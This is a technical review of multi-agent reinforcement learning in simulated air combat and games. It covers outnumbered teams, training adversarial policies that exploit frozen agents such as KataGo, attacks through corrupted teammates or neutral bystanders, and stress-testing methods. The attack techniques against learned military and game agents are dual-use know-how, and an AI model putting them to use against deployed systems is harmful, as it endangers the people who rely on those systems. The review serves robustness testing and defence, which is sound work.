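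Selmonaj and colleagues think that observing two opponents makes the commander's task simpler and more focused. This seems to conflict with the 2023 paper, which attributed poor results in large teams partly to observing only three opponents. Both could be right, since the comparison covers only three-against-three engagements.

The opponents also had no common plan, and an aircraft that acts on its own will rarely take advantage of being ignored. A coordinated team could keep two aircraft close as decoys while a third lined up its shot from farther away. A commander that observed only the nearest two would miss the third, so observing only two could easily be the worse choice against such a team.

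### Choosing targets and sharing credit

A team also has to decide who attacks whom, which researchers call target assignment. Three aircraft can choose among three opponents in 3³ = 27 ways, and ten aircraft can choose among ten opponents in ten billion ways. The Swiss commander avoids considering all these combinations by choosing a target for each aircraft separately. As a result, it may assign two aircraft to the same opponent and leave another opponent free to attack.

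Even this simple form of assignment, choosing which opponent to attack, raised the win rate by 5 to 13 percentage points in all eight versions that Selmonaj and colleagues compared. The best commander's win rate was 53.5 per cent when it could only order an attack on the nearest opponent, and 63.7 per cent when it could choose the target.

The best way to assign targets depends on the weapons. A marine, the basic soldier in the video game StarCraft II, has 45 health points and deals 6 damage per shot. Five marines shooting at the same enemy kill it with their second volley. If each shoots at a different enemy, no enemy dies until the eighth volley, and every enemy keeps shooting at full strength until then. In the Swiss simulations, a single hit destroys an aircraft, so two aircraft firing at the same target may waste a shot. Tactics that work in one simulation can be poor in the other.

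Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's actions earned the team's reward. Selmonaj and colleagues tested a shared reward, in which each aircraft received its own reward plus half of what its teammates earned:

shared reward of aircraft i = own rewardᵢ + 0.5 · Σ own rewardₖ, summed over its teammates k

Under the shared reward, if one aircraft earns 1.5 for destroying an opponent while its partner circles at a distance, the partner still gets 0.75. This scheme gave the worst results of the three tested. The stronger type of aircraft earned more in training than it did with individual rewards, and the weaker type earned less. The researchers suspect that the weaker aircraft had become "lazy agents", which collect reward for their teammates' work.

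Individual rewards did best, but policies trained with them are unlikely to learn to use decoys. An aircraft that lures an opponent into a teammate's line of fire earns nothing for it and is penalized if it gets shot down. The tests could not reveal this drawback. The opponents came from the same training, so they probably lacked this tactic, which is one of the most useful for a pair of attackers.

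Other methods divide up the team's expected reward instead. QMIX, which several air-combat and StarCraft studies use, gives each agent an estimate of how good its actions are and combines these estimates into one for the team. As Pierron and Lahire explain, the combination guarantees that the actions that look best to each agent are also best for the team. This makes decisions easy, but it rules out games where an agent's best action depends on what its partner is doing at the same time. The corridor game is one of these, because a corridor is only worth choosing if the other attacker chooses it too. A team of attackers trained with QMIX may therefore be weakest at the kind of coordination that most threatens a defender.

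### Outnumbered teams

Small battles in StarCraft II, in which each unit acts on what it can observe nearby, offer more evidence on unequal numbers. In the standard version, the game's script controls the enemy. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which two learning algorithms performed about as well when each unit knew only its identity number and the time as they did with the usual observations. Units could apparently win without observing the enemy, presumably because the script was so predictable.

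Li and colleagues replaced the script with teams trained by eight learning algorithms. In "paired" tests, two teams learn while fighting each other. In "mixed" tests, one team learns while the enemy uses one of nine fixed policies, eight learned and one scripted. The policy is chosen at random for each fight and controls every enemy unit, so the learning team never faces more than one policy in the same fight.

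| Learned side against opponents | Who controlled the opponents | Result for the learned side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 4 and 3 against 5 aircraft (Selmonaj and colleagues) | Learned flying policies, no commander | Wins, losses and draws roughly balanced |
| 5 against 6 marines (Li and colleagues, paired) | COMA, the weakest of the eight algorithms, still learning | Nearly always lost, whatever the algorithm |
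| 5 against 6 marines (mixed) | Nine fixed policies in turn | No algorithm won more than half |
| 10 against 11 marines (mixed) | Nine fixed policies in turn | Better than 5 against 6, worse than equal teams |
| 10 against 12 units of several types (mixed) | Nine fixed policies in turn | Two algorithms, DOP and VDN, clearly ahead of the rest |

The Swiss result looks far better than the StarCraft ones, although the aircraft faced much longer odds. Selmonaj and colleagues take it as evidence that their method is robust even when its aircraft are outnumbered. By Lanchester's square law, though, a side that breaks even at two against four needs units four times as effective as the enemy's, and here both sides had the same ammunition and flying policies. More likely, the opponents made poor use of their numbers, since they had no commander and spent about a quarter of their time escaping. The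 scoring also helps the smaller side, because a fight counts as a draw rather than a loss if one of its two aircraft survives until time runs out.

Li and colleagues instead take their results as a sign that current algorithms are extremely sensitive to small differences in team size. DOP, the best algorithm in their equal-team tests, could not beat COMA once COMA had one extra marine. But they also write that nine marines cannot beat ten in this game. If so, even a perfect policy would lose to a competent enemy, and a low win rate is a poor measure of the policy's quality. The policy's worst-case value is low, but its exploitability may be zero. To tell a weak policy from an unwinnable situation, we need an estimate of the best achievable result, which a table of win rates doesn't provide.

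The study's evidence on training is more encouraging. Teams that had trained against the nine policies were generally quicker to learn to beat the scripted enemy than teams that had trained only against the script, even at five against six. In direct fights, teams from both the paired and the mixed training beat teams that knew only the script. The paired teams did slightly better, which Li and colleagues attribute to training against an opponent that keeps adapting. However, the paired training ran for 10 million steps and the mixed training for 2 million, which may explain some of the difference.

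Outnumbering the opponents can also cause problems. Selmonaj and colleagues noticed that aircraft with many more allies than opponents sometimes flew out of the combat area instead of fighting. The researchers suspect the aircraft had too little training in lopsided fights.

### One against many

Neither the Swiss studies nor *StarCraft+* tested a lone agent against two or more opponents. Such tests seem uncommon in air combat, given how often Pierron and Lahire found equal teams. A fight of two against four does leave one agent facing several opponents once the smaller team loses an aircraft, but the published results do not report that phase separately.

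A simpler chase game does pit a lone learned agent against several opponents. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) trained several slow pursuers to hunt one faster prey among obstacles, and trained the prey to escape. When the pursuers trained with a method that uses information from all agents and the prey trained with an ordinary single-agent method, the pursuers touched the prey an average of 16.1 times per episode. When the two sides swapped methods, the average was 10.3. The training methods clearly mattered, but because both sides changed methods at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from better pursuit and how much from poorer escape. The game also continued after a touch, so the figures don't measure how often a prey that dies on contact would survive.

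Pluribus, a poker program that learned by self-play, is the most famous case of one program against several opponents. In *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) had it play 10,000 hands of six-player poker, each time against five professionals. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per hand, with a standard error of 0.025, which professionals consider a strong result.

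The rules barred the five professionals from colluding, and each was trying to win money from the other four as well as from Pluribus. Two colluding players could have shared their cards and timed their raises to squeeze the program. Brown and Sandholm also ran the reverse experiment, with one professional against five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information about which players were copies, so they could not deliberately collude either. The results are therefore good evidence about play against several independent opponents, but almost none about play against coordinated ones.

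### Missiles and radar

The Swiss studies all cover close-range combat. Nine of the studies in Pierron and Lahire's table actually cover combat beyond visual range, and five of those train several aircraft at least some of the time. Three of the five used WUKONG, a simulator that outsiders cannot inspect. The other two are by the makers of B-ACE, an open simulator from 2024.

B-ACE gives an aircraft full information about whatever is inside its radar cone, but teammates cannot share what they know about the enemy. This makes the simulation harder for a learning team and easier for its opponents, because attackers cannot use strategies that depend on telling each other where the defender is. A defender that does well under this restriction could still do badly against attackers with an ordinary data link.

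Other simulators simplify different things. In BVR Gym, also from 2024, opponents are always visible, but an aircraft cannot track a missile after launch and has to infer the threat. Two of the three multi-agent studies in WUKONG assume that agents know exactly where their opponents are, and use radar only to lock on and guide missiles. In such a simulation, an attacker cannot slip out of view while its partner distracts the defender.

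*BVR Sim* (2026) focuses on missile decisions that can't be reversed. These should make a second attacker more dangerous than in a cannon fight, but we can't estimate how much more from cannon-fight win rates.

### What a simulated win rate can show

Simulation is good for comparing two versions of an agent, because researchers can keep the aircraft, opponents and starting positions the same, change one thing and run a thousand fights. With that many fights, a win rate of 64 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so chance in the fights cannot explain the 15-point advantage of observing two opponents instead of three. The *StarCraft+* evaluations used only 32 fights each by default, which gives a margin of about 17 points for a win rate near 50 per cent. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating each experiment five times. Running more fights is no substitute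 for repeating the experiment, because it only measures one trained network more precisely, and a second training run might produce a better or worse one.

Applying simulator results to real aircraft is harder to justify, and small modelling choices can matter a great deal when there are several opponents. In the three-dimensional Swiss study, an aircraft in an enemy's line of fire has an 80 per cent chance of being destroyed at each simulation step, at distances of up to 3.5 km. If a step lasts 0.01 seconds, as the paper gives for its physics, an aircraft that stays in the line of fire for 0.03 seconds is destroyed 99 per cent of the time. A lone aircraft with such a weapon could destroy one attacker and turn to the next almost immediately. With a real cannon, it would have to get much closer and hold its aim for longer while the other attacker closed in. The model could therefore make an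 outnumbered aircraft look safer than it is, although the attackers' cannon are just as deadly in the model.

The Swiss simulations also count an aircraft as destroyed if it crosses the edge of the map. This takes away escape routes that a real pilot would have, so it probably makes the defender look worse. Nobody can tell from the win rates whether such errors cancel out.

Better models would help, but Pierron and Lahire point out that military radar performance is usually secret, so open research cannot fully reproduce it. The lack of human opponents may be easier to fix. Selmonaj and colleagues are connecting their agents to a commercial defence simulator in which human pilots can fly against them.

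Some of the most useful missing tests need no new technology. The three-dimensional Swiss simulator already accepts any number of aircraft on each side. Researchers could give the opponents a commander too, then run one aircraft against two with and without that commander. This would directly measure how much worse a lone defender does when its attackers coordinate, at least in a cannon fight.

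## Can opponents trained to find weaknesses beat a learned agent?

In most published attempts, opponents trained to find weaknesses beat the learned agent, often by a wide margin. An opponent trained to beat one particular policy is called an adversarial policy. It is usually far more damaging to that policy than opponents that were already available, even if it plays badly against everyone else.

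### How the attack works

The attacker first freezes the agent's policy. Because a frozen policy responds by a fixed rule, the attacker can treat it as part of the surroundings, like gravity or drag. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, express this as a substitution. Let T(s, a, v) be the probabilities of what happens next when the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action v in situation s. The attacker then faces

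T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from the victim's frozen policy

T′ includes the victim's choices, so the game is an ordinary learning problem for one player. The attacker plays many games, earns a reward whenever the victim loses, and improves by standard reinforcement learning. It doesn't need to know the victim's network weights.

This training may not find the worst possible adversary, so the damage done by the one it finds is a lower bound on exploitability. In Go, for example, a perfect policy wins at least half its games against any opponent if the players take each colour equally often. A program that wins only 3 per cent of its games against some adversary therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.47. If training finds no damaging adversary, the result gives no comparable bound, because the search may have been poor.

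*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves that the same substitution works for a team of attackers. This leaves the attackers with a cooperative learning problem, and it matters whether they learn together. In the corridor game, an attacker has nothing to learn if its partner picks corridors at random during training, but two attackers who train together can learn to always meet in the same corridor.

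### From clumsy robots to a superhuman Go program

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps to control simulated robots. In one game, a two-legged runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. The blocker from the original training won 47 per cent of the time. An adversary trained for only 20 million steps won 86 per cent of the time. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact.

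To find the cause, the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a constant. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78 per cent of the time, but it beat the adversary 99 per cent of the time. The adversary had evidently been winning because of what the runner observed. Odd behaviour alone wasn't enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of the time.

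The attack was less reliable in other games. In sumo wrestling between two-legged robots, the adversary did worse than an ordinary opponent against two of the three victims. It also did poorly against four-legged robots, possibly because their simpler bodies gave it fewer joint positions that could confuse the victim.

These robots were not especially skilled. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a stronger agent would be harder to fool, using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and is far better than any human when it searches enough. The attackers could run its network on any position but could not read the numbers inside it. When their own program looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Their program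 trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers then added a rule that KataGo could pass only when passing could not change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the attack on the protected program and got a completely different adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture.

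This cyclic attack won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Human amateurs beat the adversary easily. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, which is substantial but much less than building a better Go program would take.

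Nothing in these results suggests that an agent facing several attackers would be easier to defend. They also make it hard to argue that excellent average results show an agent is safe from targeted attacks.

### Several attackers with a limited view

SUB-PLAY extends the method to teams that see only part of the situation. In its main test, a two-dimensional chase, the victims are two or three slow pursuers that learned to work together, and the attacker controls one to four faster prey. The attacker can play without limit against the pursuers, whose policies are fixed, and knows how many there are, but sees them only partially. Depending on the experiment, observations drop out at random, pursuers beyond a set distance are invisible, or a forest hides any agent inside it.

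A single policy performs poorly when what the prey can see keeps changing, so Ma and colleagues split the problem by the number of pursuers in view. Against three pursuers, each prey has four sub-policies, for when it sees none, one, two or all three. Some of these cases are too rare to provide enough training data, so the sub-policies share experience, mostly between neighbouring sub-policies. During the chase, each prey counts the pursuers it can see and switches to the matching sub-policy.

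On average, the attack cut the pursuers' performance to between 52 and 59 per cent of the baseline, depending on what limited the view. The score combines how often the pursuers caught the prey with how many times they collided with it. The baseline was easy, because the prey moved in a straight line at constant speed and changed course at random after a collision, but the researchers also trained prey by ordinary self-play. With two prey, three pursuers and a quarter of observations missing, the pursuers caught the self-play prey in 92 per cent of episodes and the trained attackers in 58 per cent. Hand-written pursuers caught the attackers slightly more often than they caught the baseline prey, so the attackers were not simply better at escaping.

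The attack worked even when the prey could not see the pursuers. A defender therefore cannot rely on hiding from attackers during a fight if they have already practised against its policy.

### One bad teammate

An attacker may also harm a team through one of its members, by taking over that member or corrupting its sensors. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) tested the second method in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained a policy to make one member of a StarCraft II team do as much harm to the team as possible. Then they altered that member's observations so that its own network chose those harmful actions. The team's win rate dropped from 98.9 per cent to zero.

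*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) gives the attacker direct control of a minority of the team. The attacker tries to use these agents' actions to push the remaining members into bad decisions.

It is unclear how much of the loss in such attacks comes from this influence. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that losing a member may be enough to make a team fail. In their experiments, the failure rate rose severely when a single member acted at random. An experiment on minority attacks therefore needs at least two comparisons, one with the member removed and one with it acting at random. Only a loss greater than in both comparisons is good evidence that the attacker misled the others.

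### Bystanders that cause a defeat

Peng and colleagues went on to use attackers from outside the contest, either neutral units in StarCraft II or ordinary cars in a driving simulator. The neutral units cannot directly damage the victims' forces. The victims had trained with neutral units that moved at random. The researchers then kept the victims' policies fixed and trained the neutral units to make the victims fail.

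The attackers observe only their surroundings and have no access to the victims' reward, but at the end of each episode they receive a signal showing whether the victims succeeded. A recurrent network learns to divide this final result among the episode's steps, which gives the attackers a reward to learn from at each one.

With eight marines on each side, the victims' win rate against the game's own script fell from 95 to 8 per cent. In a larger battle with several types of unit, it fell from 96 to 0 per cent. On a simulated highway, three attacking cars cut the success rate of three learned drivers from 100 to 12 per cent. At an intersection, three attackers cut a lone driver's success rate from 72 to 28 per cent, one of the few results in which several trained attackers faced a single learned agent.

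The bystanders may have confused the victims, as the contorted robot did, or they may simply have got in the way. The attackers earned reward for delaying the victims as well as for getting them damaged, and three cars can box in even a perfect driver. Gleave and colleagues could separate the two explanations by blinding the victim. Without a similar test here, the win rates show that the victims' worst case is bad, but not that a better policy would have done much better.

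| Attack | Attackers against victims | Attackers' access | Effect on victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contorted blocker (Gleave and colleagues) | 1 against 1 | Unlimited games | Lost 86% instead of 47% |
| Cyclic attack on KataGo (Wang and colleagues) | 1 against 1 | Unlimited games and the network's outputs | Lost 97% at 4,096 positions per move |
| Trained prey (Ma and colleagues) | 1 to 4 against 2 or 3 | Unlimited games, partial view | Performance fell to 52–59% of baseline |
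| Corrupted teammate (Lin and colleagues) | 1 member of a team | That member's observations | Wins fell from 98.9% to 0% |
| Neutral cars on a highway (Peng and colleagues) | 3 against 3 | Unlimited episodes, partial view | Success fell from 100% to 12% |
| Neutral cars at an intersection (Peng and colleagues) | 3 against 1 | Unlimited episodes, partial view | Success fell from 72% to 28% |

### Does the damage grow with the number of attackers?

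The best available measurement of whether more attackers do more damage is small. Peng and colleagues trained one, two and three neutral attackers on three StarCraft II maps and kept everything else the same. On each map, several attackers working together did more damage than one, and the researchers conclude that, "to some extent", more attackers make the attack more effective. They did not fit a curve to the results, and three attacker counts are hardly enough to support one.

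The comparison also mixes two effects, because a third neutral unit adds both another body on the map and another learned policy. To separate the effects, an experimenter would keep three units on the map throughout and vary how many follow the trained policy while the rest move at random.

SUB-PLAY also varied the number of prey and pursuers, from one prey against three pursuers to four prey against two pursuers. Comparing these cases doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger attack, because each extra prey also changes the pursuers' task by giving them another target.

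The most important case in air combat is a lone defender whose attackers may shoot at it, and the experiment to test it would be simple in principle. Researchers would freeze one defender and train teams of one, two, three and four attackers against it, with the same training budget per attacker. They would run the series both with and without communication. As with the outnumbered marines, they would also need to estimate the best achievable result against each team.

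### Three thousand human teams

Human opponents are more varied than any a laboratory is likely to train. The largest test against humans involved OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. OpenAI trained it by self-play, mostly against its current version and partly against past ones. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, and OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days.

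Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It lost the other 42 games to 29 teams, so between one and 13 teams beat it more than once.

Those repeated wins matter more than their tiny share of the games suggests, because a team that keeps winning is either much stronger than the rest or has found a weakness it can reliably exploit.

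The trial is rare evidence about human opponents who coordinated freely, although OpenAI Five also had five players and the game allowed only a small part of its usual cast of characters. It was a shallow search for weaknesses, because the teams played an average of 2.3 games each and had little time to study their opponent. Go enthusiasts and professionals had far longer with KataGo, which they had used since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either of its weaknesses before their own programs did. A public trial can reveal weaknesses that people find by chance or skill, but it is a poor substitute for training an adversary.

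### Training against many opponents

If narrow training causes these weaknesses, the obvious remedy is to train against more varied opponents. The best-known way to do this is league training, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) used to train AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

The league contains three kinds of player. Main agents, the ones the engineers want to make strong, train against themselves and against stored copies of every kind of player. Main exploiters train against the current main agents, solely to find their weaknesses. League exploiters look for weaknesses of the league as a whole. From time to time, the system stores a frozen copy of each player. Exploiters may then start again from a policy that imitates human games, so that they look for new weaknesses instead of refining attacks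 on old ones.

The main agents meet difficult opponents more often than easy ones. One version of the rule is

chance of meeting opponent j ∝ (1 − win rate against j)ᵖ

where a larger p concentrates training on the hardest opponents. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 0.01, and one that it beats half the time gets 0.25. If these were the only two, the agent would play the harder one in 96 per cent of its games. In rock-paper-scissors, this keeps an agent from forgetting how to answer rock while it learns to answer scissors.

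AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. The rating is an average over one-on-one games, so it is weak evidence of how AlphaStar would fare against a newly trained adversary. Wang and colleagues suggest that league training may produce more robust agents than plain self-play, though it takes more computing. For a lone defender, the league would also need exploiters that train as pairs or larger teams, because a defender trained only against single opponents would never face a pincer attack.

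Adversarial training is more direct. Engineers freeze the agent and train an adversary against it, then freeze the adversary and retrain the agent against a mixture of this adversary and ordinary opponents. Finally, they freeze the retrained agent and train a new adversary against it. This last step is the test of robustness, because an agent that does well against the old adversary may only have learned to beat that one opponent.

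Gleave and colleagues ran all three steps. Retraining the runner cut the old adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. When the runner trained only against the adversary, it forgot how to handle the ordinary blocker. Training against both largely avoided this, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent. New adversaries then won at least as often as the first one had. They lay down and tripped the runner, whereas the first had made it fall without touching it.

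From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, for about half as long again as its original training. It then won 47 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 17.5 per cent when KataGo examined 100,000, still using a form of the cyclic attack.

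In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

The multi-agent results are similar. Five rounds of retraining did not stop the attack in SUB-PLAY. When Peng and colleagues retrained a StarCraft II team against three fixed neutral attackers, its win rate under attack rose from zero to 80 per cent, but its win rate without an attack fell from 95 to 35 per cent. They also tested PATROL, a defence designed for two-player games. It kept the victim's win rate at 82 per cent with one attacker, but the rate fell to 38 per cent after the attackers retrained in a changed configuration.

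Despite these failures, retraining made the agents harder to beat. Each win against the retrained KataGo took more computing than before, and Wang and colleagues think that much more adversarial training might make the computing needed to exploit the program prohibitive. The retrained runner no longer fell over just from seeing its opponent, so the next adversary had to reach it physically. The effort required for the next successful attack is probably a more useful measure of progress than whether such an attack exists.

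### What the 2025 studies add

To stop adversaries from harming themselves just to lower the victim's score, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* requires the adversary's policy to be the best response to at least one policy that the other players could follow. The method enforces this by giving the adversary a separate training partner, the manipulator. The adversary learns only to do well with this partner. The manipulator calculates how its own behaviour will change what the adversary learns next, and steers the adversary toward policies that expose the victim's weaknesses. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

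In the paper's small example, this rules out the action that always gives the victim −1. The victim then learns to mix its two actions equally, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5 against any rational partner. The method also outperformed earlier ones in several cooperative games. But in zero-sum games it is identical to ordinary adversarial training, because hurting the victim is always in the adversary's interest. It therefore offers nothing new against expendable drones whose only aim is to destroy the defender. It could help generate realistic attacks by crewed aircraft, or train a defender to work with unfamiliar teammates.

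In a second study, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested whether robustness to one kind of disturbance carries over to another. They ran more than 82,000 experiments on teams of agents that control robot hands, small drones, traffic lights and power grids, disturbing the agents' observations, their actions or the physics. Some disturbances were random noise, while others came from attackers that had learned to do as much harm as possible. The study measured robustness as performance during the disturbance and resilience as recovery after it ended.

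Teams that performed better in normal conditions also coped better with mild disturbances, but the link weakened as the disturbances grew. Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not reliably transfer to another. For example, a team that tolerated small errors in everyone's actions could fail when a single member received bad observations. A formation that passes a test against general radio noise may therefore still fail when one aircraft is jammed.

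A better combination of ordinary training settings raised robustness by an average of 35 per cent and resilience by 60 per cent, without a new algorithm. Giving all team members the same network, a common practice, could hurt, perhaps because they then share the same weaknesses. None of the experiments included an opposing team, so it is an open question whether these gains would hold against an adversary trained against the improved policy.

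### Would a real enemy get enough attempts?

All the trained adversaries described here practised against the exact policy they later faced, usually for thousands or millions of games. An enemy air force cannot fly a million sorties against a defender, and it loses aircraft each time it fails. It also has to guess how well its simulator matches reality. These limits are a reason to think the danger exists mainly in laboratories.

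The objection is partly right, because attacks do weaken when access is limited. Ma and colleagues let the victims switch among several policies. Switching made almost no difference when the attackers had trained against all of the policies. When they had trained against only a third, switching usually weakened the attack, by up to 43 per cent, though in a few cases it strengthened it slightly.

An enemy can get around this problem in several ways, however. The simplest is to capture a drone intact, since it may contain the whole policy, which the enemy can then run in a simulator as often as it likes. If a manufacturer sells the same policy to many customers, a single leaked copy also exposes all of them. Training an adversary against a small system takes little computing. Each of Gleave and colleagues' adversaries took about eight hours on four processor cores, and SUB-PLAY's attackers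 needed only about 2.4 per cent of their victims' training time.

An enemy that hasn't captured the system could record many engagements and train a network to imitate the defender. Because the copy would be imperfect, an attack developed against it might not work on the original. In video games, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, found that altered images that misled one policy also misled others trained for the same task. This is weaker evidence for air combat, because an opponent who can only manoeuvre has less control over the defender's inputs than someone who can edit its images.

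The Go results come closer. The cyclic adversary won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games against two other superhuman programs that it had never played before. But a Go expert among the researchers learned the idea from its games and applied it without a computer. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else, and other people have since beaten several more programs in the same way. The underlying idea transferred very well once a person understood it, even though the adversary's precise moves did not. Pilots could learn a tactic from a simulator in the same way.

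Defenders can respond by changing policies often, as Ma and colleagues recommend. But engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Each replacement needs its own tests, and delaying it gives the enemy more time to study the old policy.

Testers are in a better position than real adversaries because they have the defender's exact policy, the simulator and as many attempts as their budget allows. They can train teams of attackers against the defender before anyone else does.

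## How can testers search a space of situations too large to try?

Testers have to choose scenarios as well as train attackers against the defender, because trained attackers may never start from the positions where the defender is weakest. The number of possible scenarios grows very quickly with the number of adversaries.

Suppose each attacker in the running example can approach from five directions, start at five distances and follow four kinds of behaviour, which makes 5 · 5 · 4 = 100 settings. If the attackers are interchangeable, swapping them does not create a new scenario, so k attackers have

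(99 + k)! / (99! · k!)

combinations. Two attackers have 5,050, three have 171,700 and four have 4,421,275.

If each fight takes a minute to compute, one processor could run every two-attacker combination once in three and a half days, but four attackers would take more than eight years. A thousand processors would cut that to about three days, so a grid this coarse is still manageable. Real attackers, however, change what they do during a fight. If each attacker picks a new setting at ten moments, it has 100¹⁰ possible sequences, and two attackers have about 5 · 10³⁹ combinations, which is more than any computer could run.

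### What a clean record proves

One option is to sample scenarios at random. Suppose the defender survives n independent fights without a loss. If its true probability of losing is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. That leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, testers need 299 fights without a loss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Claiming a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. To allow for one loss and still claim a rate below 1 per cent, they have to plan for 473 fights from the start.

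The bound holds only for the distribution of scenarios that the testers sampled. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) report two probabilities of a near mid-air collision for the same version of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The probability was about 0.017 per cent on one large set of simulated encounters and 1.9 per cent, more than a hundred times as high, on another.

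An intelligent enemy makes this limitation much worse. If testers sample evenly from the 5,050 combinations, a failure rate of 1 per cent could mean that the defender always loses in about 50 of them, and an enemy needs to know only one. A sample of 300 fights would also have a 94 per cent chance of missing any particular combination.

### Covering combinations

Combinatorial coverage assumes that a failure usually depends on only a few settings at once. The running example has six settings (a direction, a distance and a behaviour for each attacker), which make 10,000 combinations if testers count the attackers as distinct. A well-chosen set of 25 fights includes every pair of values, such as attacker 1 from the left with attacker 2 from the right, and a well-chosen set of 125 includes every group of three.

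The 25 fights would therefore include a double flank. If the double flank works only when attacker 2 also holds back at first, the 25 fights might not include that combination, but the 125 fights would. Even then, a defender that survives the combination one time in five could pass a single trial by chance. Testers also can't estimate a failure rate from these fights, because the fights are not a random sample.

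### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable way in which a system can fail. Lee and colleagues treat this as a reinforcement learning problem. The system under test stays fixed, while a learner controls whatever is random in the simulation, such as wind, sensor noise or other pilots' manoeuvres. In each situation s, it picks a disturbance x and receives a reward:

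- log p(x | s) at each step during the run, where p is the disturbance's probability in a model of normal conditions
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is how far the system was from failing

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the learner gets the highest reward by causing a failure through the most probable sequence of disturbances. For example, two gusts with a probability of 0.1 each together reduce its reward by 4.6 points, while a single gust with a probability of 0.001 reduces it by 6.9. If either would cause the failure, the learner should choose the two gusts. The distance d gives the learner something to improve before it has found any failure.

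Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a compiled program, so they could not inspect its internal state. Their learner instead chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator and could repeat any run exactly by replaying them.

They found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 searches with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. The starting positions for the two sets came from different models, so the difference does not show that a third aircraft raised the risk. With two aircraft, they also ran ordinary random simulations for the same computing time as the search and found no near mid-air collisions.

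One of the failures with three aircraft could not have occurred with two, so no number of two-aircraft simulations would have revealed it. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, each can receive conflicting messages from the other two. In the simulated encounter, all three then got the same instruction and came together without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

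The method also works outside aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a neural-network learner found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the tree search Lee and colleagues used, and it found them more efficiently.

Combat requires one change to the method, because attackers choose tactics such as a double flank, whereas gusts of wind happen by chance. A probability model based on past fights would heavily penalise the learner for trying a new tactic, even though an enemy who had studied the defender might well choose it. Testers can avoid this by penalising the learner only for noise, weather and equipment faults, and letting the attackers manoeuvre freely. As with trained adversaries, a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the defender is safe.

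### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

Finding a failure does not tell testers how often it will occur. Importance sampling can estimate this by simulating rare, dangerous scenarios far more often than they really happen and then correcting for the difference:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ failureᵢ · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here failureᵢ is 1 if the defender loses fight i and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is how often scenario xᵢ really occurs, and q(xᵢ) is how often the testers simulate it.

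Suppose double flanks make up 1 in 1,000 real fights, and the defender loses 80 per cent of them and no other fights. Its true failure rate is 0.08 per cent, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would probably contain one loss or none. If the testers make half of the 1,000 simulations double flanks, they can expect about 400 losses. Each counts as 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of a loss, so the estimate is again 0.08 per cent. The testers would need about 830,000 ordinary simulations to get an equally precise estimate.

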